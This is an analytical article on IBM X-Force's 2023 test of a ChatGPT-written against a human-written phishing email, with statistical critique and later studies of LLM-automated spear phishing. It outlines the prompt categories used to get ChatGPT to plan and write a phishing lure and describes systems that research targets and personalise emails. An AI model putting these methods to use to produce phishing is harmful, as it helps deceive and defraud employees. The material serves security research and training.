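# IBM X-Force's 2023 test of ChatGPT-written against human-written phishing emails

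## What IBM tested and what it reported

On 24 October 2023, IBM published the results of a test comparing a phishing email written by ChatGPT with one written by a team of IBM's professional hackers. Each email went to more than 800 employees of the same healthcare company. The human email had a click rate of 14%, compared with 11% for the ChatGPT email, but by IBM's count the human email took about 16 hours to write and the ChatGPT email took five minutes.

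### Phishing, and why companies phish their own staff

Phishing means sending a message under a false identity to get the recipient to click a link, give up a password or take another harmful step. It is a form of social engineering, which means getting access or information by manipulating people instead of breaking into machines. According to Kosinski's *What is phishing?*, an IBM explainer, the attacker typically poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a boss, a colleague or a familiar brand. The lure is the story used in the email to get the click. H-ISAC's *Phishing Guidance* (2023), a health-sector bulletin published five days before IBM's result, lists stealing login details and installing malicious software as the attackers' main purposes.

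SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, an interview with the leader of IBM's test, distinguishes mass phishing from spear phishing. Criminals who send mass phishing emails use one template for many people and count on a few falling for it. Spear phishing takes more time and skill, because the attacker uses information about a particular person or organisation to write for them. The two emails in the test differed in the same way, since ChatGPT wrote for healthcare employees in general and IBM's team wrote for the staff of one company.

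Employers also send their own staff harmless phishing emails to test or train them, a practice called simulated phishing. A user guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023), published a month after IBM's test, notes that the people who run these programmes use the results partly to judge how exposed their organisation is. An exercise usually produces a click rate, which is the share of recipients who clicked the link, and a report rate, which is the share who reported the email as suspicious. Neither rate means much without some idea of how hard the email was to spot, so NIST offers a scale for rating that difficulty.

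### The people behind the test

X-Force Red is a team of hackers inside IBM's security business. Clients pay it to attack them so that they can find and fix their weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Much of its work is on networks and applications, but it also runs simulated phishing campaigns. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2022* (2022) gives an average click rate of 17.8% for the team's targeted campaigns in 2020 and 2021, rising to 53.2% when the team followed up with phone calls. Clients have reason to want this service, since the same report found that attackers had used phishing to get in during 41% of the incidents that IBM's responders dealt with in 2021.

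Stephanie Carruthers, who led the ChatGPT test and wrote it up, is chief people hacker at X-Force Red and runs its global team of social engineers. IBM's *Stephanie Carruthers*, a short staff biography, lists assessments for start-ups, Fortune 100 companies and government agencies, and a black badge from the social engineering contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. By her own account, she had nearly a decade of experience and had written hundreds of phishing emails when the test began. The human side in the test was therefore strong. Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* pointed out that the usual phishing email comes from someone far less practised, often writing in a second language.

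### Why the question came up in 2023

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that is trained on text and writes in response to instructions. In March 2023 David C and Paul J, two technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *ChatGPT and large language models* that criminals might use such systems to write convincing phishing emails in several languages. They thought this would mainly help attackers who had the technical skill but did not know their targets' language.

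Europol, the EU's police agency, followed later that month. Its staff had tested ChatGPT on potentially criminal tasks in a series of expert workshops. They found that it opened new opportunities for phishing, online fraud and other crimes that rely on social engineering, according to Riehle's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*. The agency called ChatGPT "a useful tool for phishing purposes", as quoted in The Star's *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023).

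These experts judged how the text looked but did not measure whether employees would click on it, so IBM set out to do that. Carruthers also had a personal interest in the answer. In a later article, *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot*, Kosinski and Carruthers recall that people kept asking her in those first months whether AI would take her job. She thought it could not, at least until a model could understand a particular person and build a campaign around them.

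### The ChatGPT email

The team settled on five prompts after a period of trial and refinement. IBM published them as categories:

1. the main concerns of employees in the industry, here healthcare;
2. the social engineering techniques the email should use;
3. the marketing techniques it should use;
4. the person or company it should impersonate;
5. the email itself, drawing on the four earlier answers.

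For the first category, ChatGPT's answers included career advancement, job stability and fulfilling work. The chosen sender was an internal human resources manager. ChatGPT then wrote an email about career advancement at the company, with the subject line "Unlock your Future: Limited Advancements at Company X" (IBM masked the company's name). None of the categories required facts about this particular employer, and the topic would have suited almost any large workplace.

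Accounts differ on how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. VentureBeat says the chatbot chose the techniques and the sender, while TechRepublic (2023) says the researchers told it which techniques to use. IBM's fuller description, in which the team asked ChatGPT to make the selections, fits VentureBeat's version better. If that version is right, ChatGPT devised the strategy as well as the wording in response to the researchers' questions.

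Carruthers did more work than the five prompts suggest. She told SecurityWeek's *The $64k Question* that she had spent hours finding out which prompts worked and that the first results were "garbage". The early drafts also read as slightly robotic, and when she tried to make the writing warmer, it mostly became colder or erratic. She was happy with the final version, and in IBM's post she called the ChatGPT emails fairly persuasive even to someone in her line of work.

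### The human email

As it does with any client, X-Force Red began by gathering open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information about a target from public sources. The team looked at the company's official blog, LinkedIn and Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. A blog post described the recent launch of an employee wellness programme, around the time the company finished several prominent projects. Employees praised the programme on Glassdoor, and the team found its manager on LinkedIn.

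The human-written email addressed each recipient by name and invited them to fill in an "Employee Wellness Survey". It appeared to come from someone with the authority to send it and included a genuine link to one of the finished projects. The survey had five questions, would take a few minutes, and was due that Friday. Carruthers said the deadline was meant to add some urgency while keeping the request small.

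According to IBM's post, surveys usually make poor lures because employees either see them as a warning sign or ignore them. The team chose one only because its research had turned up such a good fit.

It is unclear whether the team knew what ChatGPT had written when it wrote this email. VentureBeat reports that the team started after ChatGPT had produced its version, but Help Net Security's *Humans are still better than AI at crafting phishing emails* says that they worked at the same time. If VentureBeat is right about the order, the team could have known what was in ChatGPT's email.

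### Two companies drop out

Three organisations agreed to take part, but two withdrew before the team sent their employees any emails. According to IBM, they withdrew after reviewing both emails because they expected a high success rate. Axios reported that the two companies had seen what ChatGPT could write and feared that too many of their employees would fall for it. In Axios's account, ChatGPT's writing alone led them to withdraw, while in IBM's, the human email may have mattered as much or more. TechRepublic, like IBM, refers to the emails in the plural, and it attributes the decision to the companies' chief information security officers.

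A third version, in SiliconANGLE's *IBM study indicates near parity between human and AI phishing attempts* (2023), wrongly presents the withdrawals as a reaction to the study's remarkable results. According to the passage it quotes from Carruthers, the companies withdrew while they were reviewing the emails, before there were any results.

### The mailing and the numbers

That left one organisation, a global healthcare company based in Canada. IBM ran an A/B test there, sending the first email to one group of employees and the second to another, then comparing the responses.

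IBM's post gives the group size as "over 800" or "more than 800" for each email, and Help Net Security repeats this. SecurityWeek rounds it to 800 for each, and ABA Banking Journal gives a total of roughly 1,600. The Decoder's *AI-generated phishing emails are closing in on human effectiveness, IBM study reveals* says the two emails went "to over 800 employees in an A/B test", which could mean 800 people in all, or about 400 for each email, but IBM's wording rules that out. The reports also differ on who these people were. Axios refers to the company's roughly 1,600 employees, as if the test covered the whole workforce, while SecurityWeek says that IBM selected 1,600 staff members. IBM's post gives no exact head count and does not explain how the team decided who got which email.

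Every outlet that printed click rates gave the same ones, 14% for the human email and 11% for ChatGPT's, a gap of 3 percentage points. TechRepublic mistakenly called this a "3% better click rate", but 14 is about 27% more than 11. In IBM's post, Carruthers gave these figures only in charts. Carruthers wrote in the text only that the humans won by a very narrow margin and that recipients reported the ChatGPT email at a higher rate.

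The sources agree slightly less on the report rates. All those that give a figure for the ChatGPT email put it at 59%. For the human email, SecurityWeek, ABA Banking Journal and The HIPAA Journal's *AI Can Save Phishers 2 Days Per Campaign* give 52%, while VentureBeat gives 51%. The figure is probably 52%, since three of the four outlets give it, but the difference matters little because the ChatGPT email was reported more often by 7 or 8 points. In both groups, far more people reported the email than clicked on it. A recipient could do both or neither, and at least 30% of each group did neither.

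TechRepublic reports that the company's usual click rate for phishing emails was 8%, which ChatGPT's email exceeded by 3 percentage points and the human-written one by 6. Both fell short of X-Force Red's average across its clients, 18%, which looks like the 17.8% from the team's targeted campaigns of 2020 and 2021, rounded up. TechRepublic gives a likely reason for the company's low rate, a monthly programme that sends staff phishing emails built from templates. Template emails may be easier to recognise than custom ones, or staff may have learned to be careful from the monthly tests, but the article does not say which.

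### How IBM accounted for the human win

The first of three reasons Carruthers gave in IBM's post was emotional intelligence. She argued that people understand emotions in a way that AI does not, and can tell a story that feels real to the reader. As an example, she said her team had picked a subject that was actually going on inside the organisation, while ChatGPT had picked a broad theme.

Her second reason was personalisation. The human email opened with the recipient's name and referred to something legitimate that brought employees a tangible benefit. Her third reason was the subject line. "Employee Wellness Survey" is short and describes the email's topic, whereas she thought ChatGPT's line about limited advancements was long enough to raise suspicion before anybody opened the message. VentureBeat linked the ChatGPT email's higher report rate to the same weaknesses.

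In interviews she mostly repeated the first reason. "The AI one, it still kind of felt cold and robotic to me," she told Axios. According to the same article, she did not expect the chatbot to turn novices into capable phishers. She thought it would mainly speed up the work of experienced hackers for the time being, because users still needed some background knowledge to get good results.

The humans' win reassured her less than its narrow margin unsettled her. She told both VentureBeat and SecurityWeek that before the project she would have backed the humans "hands down". After working on the prompts and seeing the output, she was worried about who would win. She asked Axios what the technology would be like in five years if it could already do this, then changed five years to six months.

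## What a test of two emails can and cannot show

A gap of 3 percentage points between two groups of about 800 people could come from the emails or from luck. Some employees are much more likely to click than others, and even a fair split will usually put a few more of those likely to click in one group. IBM published no estimate of how large that effect could be, so the figures below are an independent calculation from the published rates, assuming exactly 800 recipients per email.

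### The gap in clicks

With 800 recipients each, the human email's 14% comes to 112 clicks and ChatGPT's 11% to 88, a difference of 24.

The usual way to judge such a gap is to suppose that the two emails were equally tempting and ask how often chance would still produce it. The best estimate of their shared click rate is then 200 clicks out of 1,600, or 12.5%. That rate and the group sizes give the standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically stray from zero by chance:

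√(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/800 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.0165, or 1.65 percentage points

Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives z, here 3/1.65, or about 1.8. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, which means that if the emails were equally tempting, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. This result narrowly misses that threshold, but the miss means little, because one more click on the human email and one fewer on ChatGPT's would have brought p just below it. The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is calculated by a method that captures the true gap in 95% of repeated tests, and here it runs from about -0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. The data are consistent with the human email being much better than ChatGPT's or with the two being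 equally good.

Rounding makes the result even less certain. The published 14% could be anywhere from 13.5% to 14.5%, and the 11% anywhere from 10.5% to 11.5%, so the gap could be as small as 2 points, with a p-value of about 0.23, or as large as 4 points, with a p-value of about 0.02.

A larger test would have had more statistical power, which is the chance of getting a significant result when there is a real difference. If the true click rates were 14% and 11%, a test with 800 recipients per email would have a power of about 44%. About 1,900 recipients per email would raise it to 80%, a common target. If the two companies that withdrew had each supplied as many people as the third, IBM would have had about 2,400 per email.

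Ho, Mirian and colleagues used a power calculation to set group sizes for an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). They needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and they had nearly 4,000.

### The gap in reports

The same calculation gives a clearer result for the report rates. With 800 recipients each, 59% is 472 reports of the ChatGPT email and 52% is 416 reports of the human one. For this 7-point difference, z is about 2.8 and p is about 0.005, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points. Even if the percentages were rounded in the least favourable way, p stays below 0.02, and VentureBeat's figure of 51% for the human email would strengthen the result. The evidence that employees reported the ChatGPT email more often is therefore stronger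 than the evidence that they clicked on it less.

Both report rates are oddly high. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025) gives a report rate of 10.5% across 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. The monthly tests at IBM's client may have taught its staff to report almost anything suspicious. Or the percentages may cover only some recipients, such as those who opened the email. The evidence for a real gap would then be weaker, because each percentage would be based on fewer people.

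### What IBM did not publish

Raw counts would have removed the doubts about rounding and about who the percentages describe. They might also have shown whether automated clicks were a problem. Some email security systems open links to check them, and a simulation can record each visit as an employee's click. Ho and colleagues found that Microsoft's software had done this in two months of their study, and they removed those clicks. IBM did not report any such check, and 24 automated clicks would be enough to create or erase the gap it reported.

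How IBM assigned staff to the two emails matters more. All the p-values above assume that IBM split the staff at random and that each person decided alone. If it split them by department or site, the gap could come from differences between the two groups of staff. Such differences can be large. In *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, an analysis by Pistachio, which sells phishing simulations, the share of staff who clicked at least once in a year ranged from 26% in one department to 41% in another, although the tests were about equally hard.

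An employee who spots a suspicious email may also warn the whole office, so that dozens of people report it because of one person's judgement. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, tried to limit this by randomly dividing the staff of 20 European companies into 30 groups and sending each person's email at a random time in the month. If many employees at IBM's client acted on warnings, the true p-values for both clicks and reports are higher than the calculated ones.

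IBM also did not say which version of ChatGPT it used. By October 2023, free users had GPT-3.5, and paying users could also use GPT-4, a stronger model. Without knowing the version, nobody can repeat the test properly or tell whether 11% was the best ChatGPT could do at the time.

### One email on each side

Even if a repeat with many thousands of employees confirmed the 3-point gap, it would show only that one email about a wellness survey drew more clicks at this company than one about career advancement. It would not show whether humans write better phishing emails than AI, because the test used only one email from each.

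The IBM test lacked what Wells and Windschitl call "stimulus sampling" in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), the practice of testing several examples of each category. With only one example, the effect of its peculiarities gets mixed up with the effect of the category, and adding participants does not separate the two. They argue that the sample size of such an experiment is in effect one.

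Their evidence includes several studies in which mock jurors watched either a child or an adult give the same scripted testimony. Most of these studies compared one particular child with one particular adult. Some found the child less credible, some found no difference, and others found the child more credible. Wells and two colleagues then repeated the test with 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

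Wells and Windschitl suggest that the problem is easier to see when researchers name the example instead of the category. IBM's finding would then be that the email "Employee Wellness Survey" beat the email "Unlock your Future: Limited Advancements at Company X", which sounds much less like a conclusion about AI.

The emails also differed in the research behind them, the lure, the use of the recipient's name, the subject line and the deadline. These differences had little to do with whether ChatGPT or a person wrote the emails. Each is a confound, meaning it could explain a result credited to the choice of writer.

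IBM gave three explanations for why the human-written email did better. Two of them, personalisation and the subject line, partly concern features that anyone could have changed in the ChatGPT email within a minute. The third, emotional intelligence, depends on the team's choice of a real programme inside the company. ChatGPT was very unlikely to choose that programme because nobody gave it the company's blog. Carruthers told TechRepublic that the project had not tested whether AI could help with the research.

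Although these confounds mostly favoured the humans, the test does not show that ChatGPT would have won on equal terms. IBM says surveys usually make poor lures, so the human email may have had a handicap too, and nobody knows how much each feature helped or hurt.

The ChatGPT email also depended on human skill. Carruthers designed the prompts, and she told SecurityWeek that she had very solid principles behind what she asked for. The test therefore compared experts who had researched the company with an expert who used ChatGPT and did no research. It did not measure how well a beginner would do with ChatGPT. Later experiments did more to separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

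### How much click rates vary between lures

One example per category would matter little if all phishing emails drew about the same number of clicks. They do not. The study by Ho and colleagues offers a close comparison, because it took place in the same sector and the same year. Between January and October 2023, nearly 20,000 employees received simulated phishing emails based on ten templates from one vendor's library. These were the average click rates:

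| Lure | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.82% |
| Login problem | 1.85% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.62% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 8.99% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.20% |
| Docusign document | 9.63% |
| Building evacuation | 10.33% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.60% |
| Dress code | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | 30.80% |

The open enrolment and vacation policy lures both concerned staff benefits, yet the second drew four times as many clicks. The ten lures make 45 pairs, and in 34 of them the click rates differ by 3 points or more. Two lures picked at random would therefore usually differ by at least as much as IBM's human-written and AI-written emails did. Timing may account for part of the spread, since the emails went out in different months. Training accounts for little of it, because trained employees' click rate was on average only 1.7 points lower than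 that of untrained ones.

Tóth and colleagues found a similar spread among 31 templates, with success rates from 0% to 36%. The extremes are unreliable because they came from emails that only one or two of the 30 groups received. Among templates that went to at least 20 groups, success rates still ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

A confidence interval like the one calculated above leaves all this out. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, show how to include it. The usual standard error (SE) measures only the chance variation from assigning people to groups. To generalise beyond the topic tested, a researcher also needs σ, the standard deviation of the effect across topics. The full standard error is then √(SE² + σ²). In their worked example, a political survey experiment with 1,000 participants, the usual interval was only about 55% as wide as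 it should have been and captured the typical effect 72% of the time instead of 95%.

For phishing emails the correction could be far larger. The ten rates from UC San Diego Health have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the gap between two emails drawn at random from such a pool would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If σ is about 14 points, the 95% interval around IBM's 3-point gap runs from about -25 to 31 points. This rough illustration is probably too pessimistic, because emails all written to get the most clicks should vary less than assorted templates. But even a fraction of that variation would be enough to obscure a 3-point gap.

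A better test might need only a few more emails. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, notes that earlier methodologists asked for dozens or even hundreds of examples, so that the average would hold for examples nobody had tested. He thinks five to ten can be more than enough in many situations, if researchers choose them carefully and look at each result separately. In his view, the main reason to use several is to find out whether the effect has the cause that researchers think it has. If IBM had sent five emails from each side, a human lead in all five would have been much stronger evidence than a lead that came from one unusually good survey email.

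### Sixteen hours against five minutes

IBM's time comparison has had at least as much influence as its click rates, but its two figures measure different things. Sixteen hours is how long Carruthers's team generally takes to build a phishing email, including research on the target, as TechRepublic explains. IBM did not present it as the time spent on the email in this test, and it is unclear whether it means elapsed time or the combined hours of several people. Five minutes is how long ChatGPT took with finished prompts, excluding the hours Carruthers spent working out which prompts to use.

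Taken at face value, the figures show ChatGPT getting about 150 times as many clicks per hour of work. The human email got 112 clicks for 16 hours of work, or 7 per hour, while the ChatGPT email got 88 clicks for five minutes of work, or 1,056 per hour.

ChatGPT's roughly 150-fold advantage in clicks per hour depends heavily on which hours are counted. IBM excluded the time needed to set up the sending infrastructure, which an attacker needs whoever writes the email. If set-up took eight hours in both cases, the advantage would shrink to little more than twofold. Counting prompt development has a similar effect. Carruthers did not say how many hours she spent on it, but at about 12.5 hours the ChatGPT email would only have matched the human-written email's 7 clicks per hour at this one company.

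But an attacker with more than one target can reuse the prompts. The team designed them for whole industries, so writing an email for another healthcare company would take only five more minutes, while the human team would have to redo its research. The table assumes 12.5 hours of prompt development, no set-up time, and 1,600 staff at every company, with half receiving each email and the same click rates throughout.

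| Companies targeted | Human hours | Human clicks per hour | ChatGPT hours | ChatGPT clicks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7 | 12.6 | 7 |
| 10 | 160 | 7 | 13.3 | 66 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 7 | 20.8 | 422 |

The time saving is therefore real for anyone who attacks many companies, and it would remain even if the five-minute figure were far off. It is much less relevant to an attack on one carefully chosen company, where a single stolen password may be enough and an attacker might willingly spend two days to improve the odds.

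### What a click rate leaves out

A click can do damage by itself if the link installs malicious software. But if the attacker wants a password, the employee still has to type it in, and IBM published nothing on how many would have done so. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own study.

Many people who click seem to go no further. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an American university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them. In the campaigns that recorded login details, recipients entered them in 2.99% of cases. The two rates cover different sets of campaigns, so their ratio only roughly indicates how many people who click go on to enter their details.

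The numbers of clicks and stolen passwords can also change at different rates. Pistachio sent 2,473,158 simulated attacks to 1,288 organisations over a year and based its findings on the 648 with complete records. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that clicks fell by 27% and leaks of login details by 41% between the six-month and twelve-month stages of the programme. The share of clicks that ended in a leak must therefore have dropped by about a fifth. The groups of people compared at each stage overlapped but were not identical, and Pistachio sells the training. Even so, its figures give reason not to treat clicks as a stand-in for stolen passwords.

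In IBM's test, the email with fewer clicks could therefore have done more harm. If the 88 people who clicked on ChatGPT's email had been 27% more likely to enter a password than the 112 who clicked on the human one, both emails would have yielded the same number of passwords. It is just as possible that people who clicked on the human email were more likely to log in, since they may have believed the wellness programme was real.

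Reports also complicate the comparison, because they let a security team warn staff and delete an email from other inboxes, which is why Pistachio counts reporting as a sign of resilience. By the published rates, IBM's client received 3.7 reports for every click on the human email and 5.4 for every click on ChatGPT's. But Hydari and colleagues point out that an employee can click first and report afterwards, and a report is less useful once the attacker has the password. With more than 400 reports of each email, the security team would have heard about either attack. The damage would have depended on how many people clicked before the first reports came in, and IBM did not give the times of the clicks or the reports.

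## Other experiments comparing AI-written and human-written phishing

In two tests from earlier in 2023, as in IBM's, human-written phishing emails did better than AI-written ones. Later experiments found little difference between the two when the emails contained no personal information. In the most informative of these, from August 2026, personalisation raised click rates for both, but more for the human-written emails.

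### Two tests before IBM's

Both early tests are outdated because they used much older versions of ChatGPT. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, published the first in March 2023. It gave ChatGPT and a team of human social engineers the same brief and one afternoon to write, then sent four pairs of emails to 53,127 people in more than 100 countries. The click rate was 4.2% for the human emails and 2.9% for ChatGPT's, so the human rate was 45% higher. Hoxhunt's write-up also gives the human lead as 69%, but that figure is ChatGPT's click rate as a percentage of the human rate.

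If each side's emails went to about half of these people, luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. Hoxhunt's test was also fairer than IBM's because both sides worked from the same brief and it compared four pairs of emails. But Hoxhunt combined the results of the four pairs, so one unusually good human email could account for much of the lead. The test also predates GPT-4, and the company said better prompts would probably have improved ChatGPT's results.

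That August, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, reported a much larger human lead. They recruited 112 people through flyers and university mailing lists and sent each of them one of four emails offering a Starbucks gift card:

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19–28% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| Written by people using expert rules | 69–79% |
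| Written by GPT-4 with the expert rules | 43–81% |

The lower figures include everyone, while the higher ones leave out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up survey, since they may never have seen the email.

Even with about 28 people per group, the gap between the human experts and GPT-4 is too large to attribute easily to chance. But the experts' email included a logo and the name of the recipients' university, which GPT-4's lacked. As in IBM's test, anyone could have added those features to the AI email. The expert rules also came from one of the paper's authors, Arun Vishwanath. Rates were high throughout partly because the recruits had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and were expecting a real gift card for taking part.

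### The same lures, written twice

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) also tested a model that is now outdated, but its design is better than IBM's because it did more to isolate the effect of the writing. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional identical instructions for three emails, then lightly edited the human versions so that each pair matched in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. The emails went to all 9,129 employees of a large public university and appeared to come from inside it.

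| Lure | Human click rate | GPT-4 click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-4's overall lead comes almost entirely from the eclipse email. The paper marks that lead as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, similar to IBM's result, which favored the human-written email. The lure mattered far more than the writer. The supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer. If the researchers had tested only one pair, as IBM did, they would have found a clear win for AI with the eclipse email and a tie with either of the others.

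Bethany and colleagues also counted how many people entered data after clicking, a figure IBM did not publish. About 44% of those who clicked did so, whether a human or an AI wrote the email. The share varied much more between lures, from about half for the supervisor's request to less than a quarter for the job offer. In this experiment, click rates were therefore a fair way to compare the danger of human and AI writers, but they understated how much more dangerous the supervisor's request was than the job offer.

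The main weakness is that the researchers edited the human emails to be closer to GPT-4's, which may have removed some of what a skilled writer would have done differently. Neither writer researched individual recipients, so the near-tie applies to wording and not to the kind of research that Carruthers's team did for IBM.

*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) describes a still larger experiment, which also did not involve researching individual recipients. It compared traditional phishing, phishing with QR codes and LLM-written phishing among employees of three organisations. A later paper, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), gives the number of participants as 36,699. Some click rates exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies, and the LLM emails sometimes did better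 than the traditional ones. These results support the view that an LLM can write a competitive email for a whole workforce, but they do not show how well it would do if given information about each person.

### AI that researches its targets

The humans in IBM's test had an advantage because they studied the company and ChatGPT did not. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) nearly reversed this in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. Their system used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to look up each recipient online and write that person an individual email. The human experts wrote a single email about a research project, general enough to suit everyone in the group that received it.

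The 101 recruits were students and others with university ties. The click rate was 12% for the control, an adapted spam email, 54% for both the experts' email and the fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes improved. The researchers judged that the system had found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases. About 40% of the people who gave reasons for trusting an AI email mentioned the personal details, compared with about 20% for the experts' email.

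The groups were too small for this result to prove that AI had caught up. With about 25 people in each, a tie is consistent with either side being ahead by as much as 27 percentage points. In 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' email, the link mistakenly ran on through the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference may be chance, but it makes the human figure even less certain.

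The study shows that AI could carry out the research step missing from IBM's test, but not whether it did the research and writing as well as a person, because no human in the experiment wrote individual emails.

### Separating the writer from the research

Czybik and colleagues filled that gap by varying the writer and the personalisation separately. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Some emails were generic, with the same text for everyone, and others used public information about the recipient. Humans and LLMs wrote emails of both kinds, which gave four groups:

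| Writer | Generic emails | Personalised emails |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.1% (79 of 1,918) | 24.2% (24 of 99) |
| LLM | 3.7% (65 of 1,735) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |

The figures in brackets are clicks and delivered emails. Before delivery failures, the generic groups had 2,166 people for the human email and 2,165 for the LLM one, and the personalised groups had 100 people for human emails and 3,310 for LLM ones. The paper gives the rate for LLM-personalised emails as 10.0% because it divided clicks by emails sent for that group and by emails delivered for the others.

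IBM in effect compared a personalised human email with a generic LLM one (the top right and bottom left of this table), so its test could not separate the effect of the writer from that of the research. The same comparison at TU Braunschweig would have shown humans ahead by 24.2% to 3.7%. But generic human emails did no better there than generic LLM ones, so humans led only when the emails were personalised. The two tests are not exactly parallel, because IBM's team researched a company rather than each employee.

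The comparison of the personalised emails is also fairer than IBM's. The human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, had the same kind of public information and the same choice of senders as the LLMs, and spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing the email. Since every recipient got a different email, the result does not depend on how well a single lure happened to work. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, although with only 99 human emails the true human rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

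The result depends on one human writer, and another might have done better or worse. The generic half still compares only one email per side, a password reset written by a human and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. Their similar click rates could hide a difference between the writers if one lure was stronger.

The choice of models probably held the LLMs back more. The researchers used small open models, run on their own hardware, for the personalised emails, both to reflect an attacker who avoids online services and to protect the employees' privacy. The models came from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families and had at most 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Czybik and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound, and in a small trial they found that ChatGPT produced better profiles of people. They also treat the human emails as an upper bound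 for more advanced models. That is harder to accept, because a better model could beat one researcher who had seven minutes per email.

### How much personalisation helped

Reported figures for the effect of personalisation in the experiment vary. The paper's abstract says that LLM-based spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate. Elsewhere the paper gives a factor of 2.74, which matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including the human-written ones, divided by the rate for all generic emails. Without the human-written emails, the factor is about 2.6. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from one of the institutes involved, gives both "three times" and "2.4 times". The 2.4 figure fits a comparison of the LLM-personalised emails with the human-written generic one, but the paper uses 2.4 for the lead of human-written personalised emails over LLM-written ones.

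All these comparisons with generic emails have a confound. Only people with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most people who received a generic one had none, and the two groups may differ in how often they read or click on emails. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 emails delivered, 32 (5.9%) drew a click. Compared with that rate, LLM personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5), which is considerably less than the headline suggests.

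LLM-personalised emails had a click rate of 12.7% among people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% among those with the longest. The researchers found that with longer profiles, the models kept less of the personal detail and matched the person's actual interests less closely, which may explain the difference. The generic emails give little support to another explanation, that people with a large public presence are more careful, since both groups clicked on 5.5% of them, although that is only ten clicks per group.

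The university had warned staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also exempted the emails from its spam filter, but this should have made little difference, because its security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested those systems against the attacks. Neither measure should have favoured one writer much over the other.

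### What an email costs

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an LLM-personalised email at about $0.03, based on $120 for 4,010 emails. Another passage in the paper gives $150 for 3,310, or nearer $0.05 each. Each email took about 45 seconds of computing time, compared with seven minutes for the human expert. At $0.03 an email, each click on the LLM emails cost about $0.30, while each click on the human emails took about 29 minutes of an expert's time.

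Heiding and colleagues arrived at a similar figure in 2026, about four cents per email. When two of them did the same research and writing by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. Like IBM's five minutes, these low costs leave out the work of building the system. Heiding's team estimated that work at 260 hours, worth about $16,000. By their calculation, an attacker would have to target between about 2,800 and 46,000 people to recover that cost, depending on how many clicks earned money. As with IBM's prompts, the saving is greatest for someone who attacks many people.

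### A study of text messages

In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a Brigham Young University study, participants ranked text messages aimed at them from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would intend to click. The study measured these intentions, not whether anyone actually fell for a message. In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI had beaten humans in the study. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, the messages "fooled people" 28% of the time when AI wrote them and 21% when humans did.

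Each person judged human and GPT-4 messages side by side, so differences between groups of recipients could not distort the comparison. But people who know they are judging scams may not behave as they would on a busy day. The human-written messages may also have been weaker than IBM's. According to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), cybersecurity students prepared the messages, and the study began about three years before the article.

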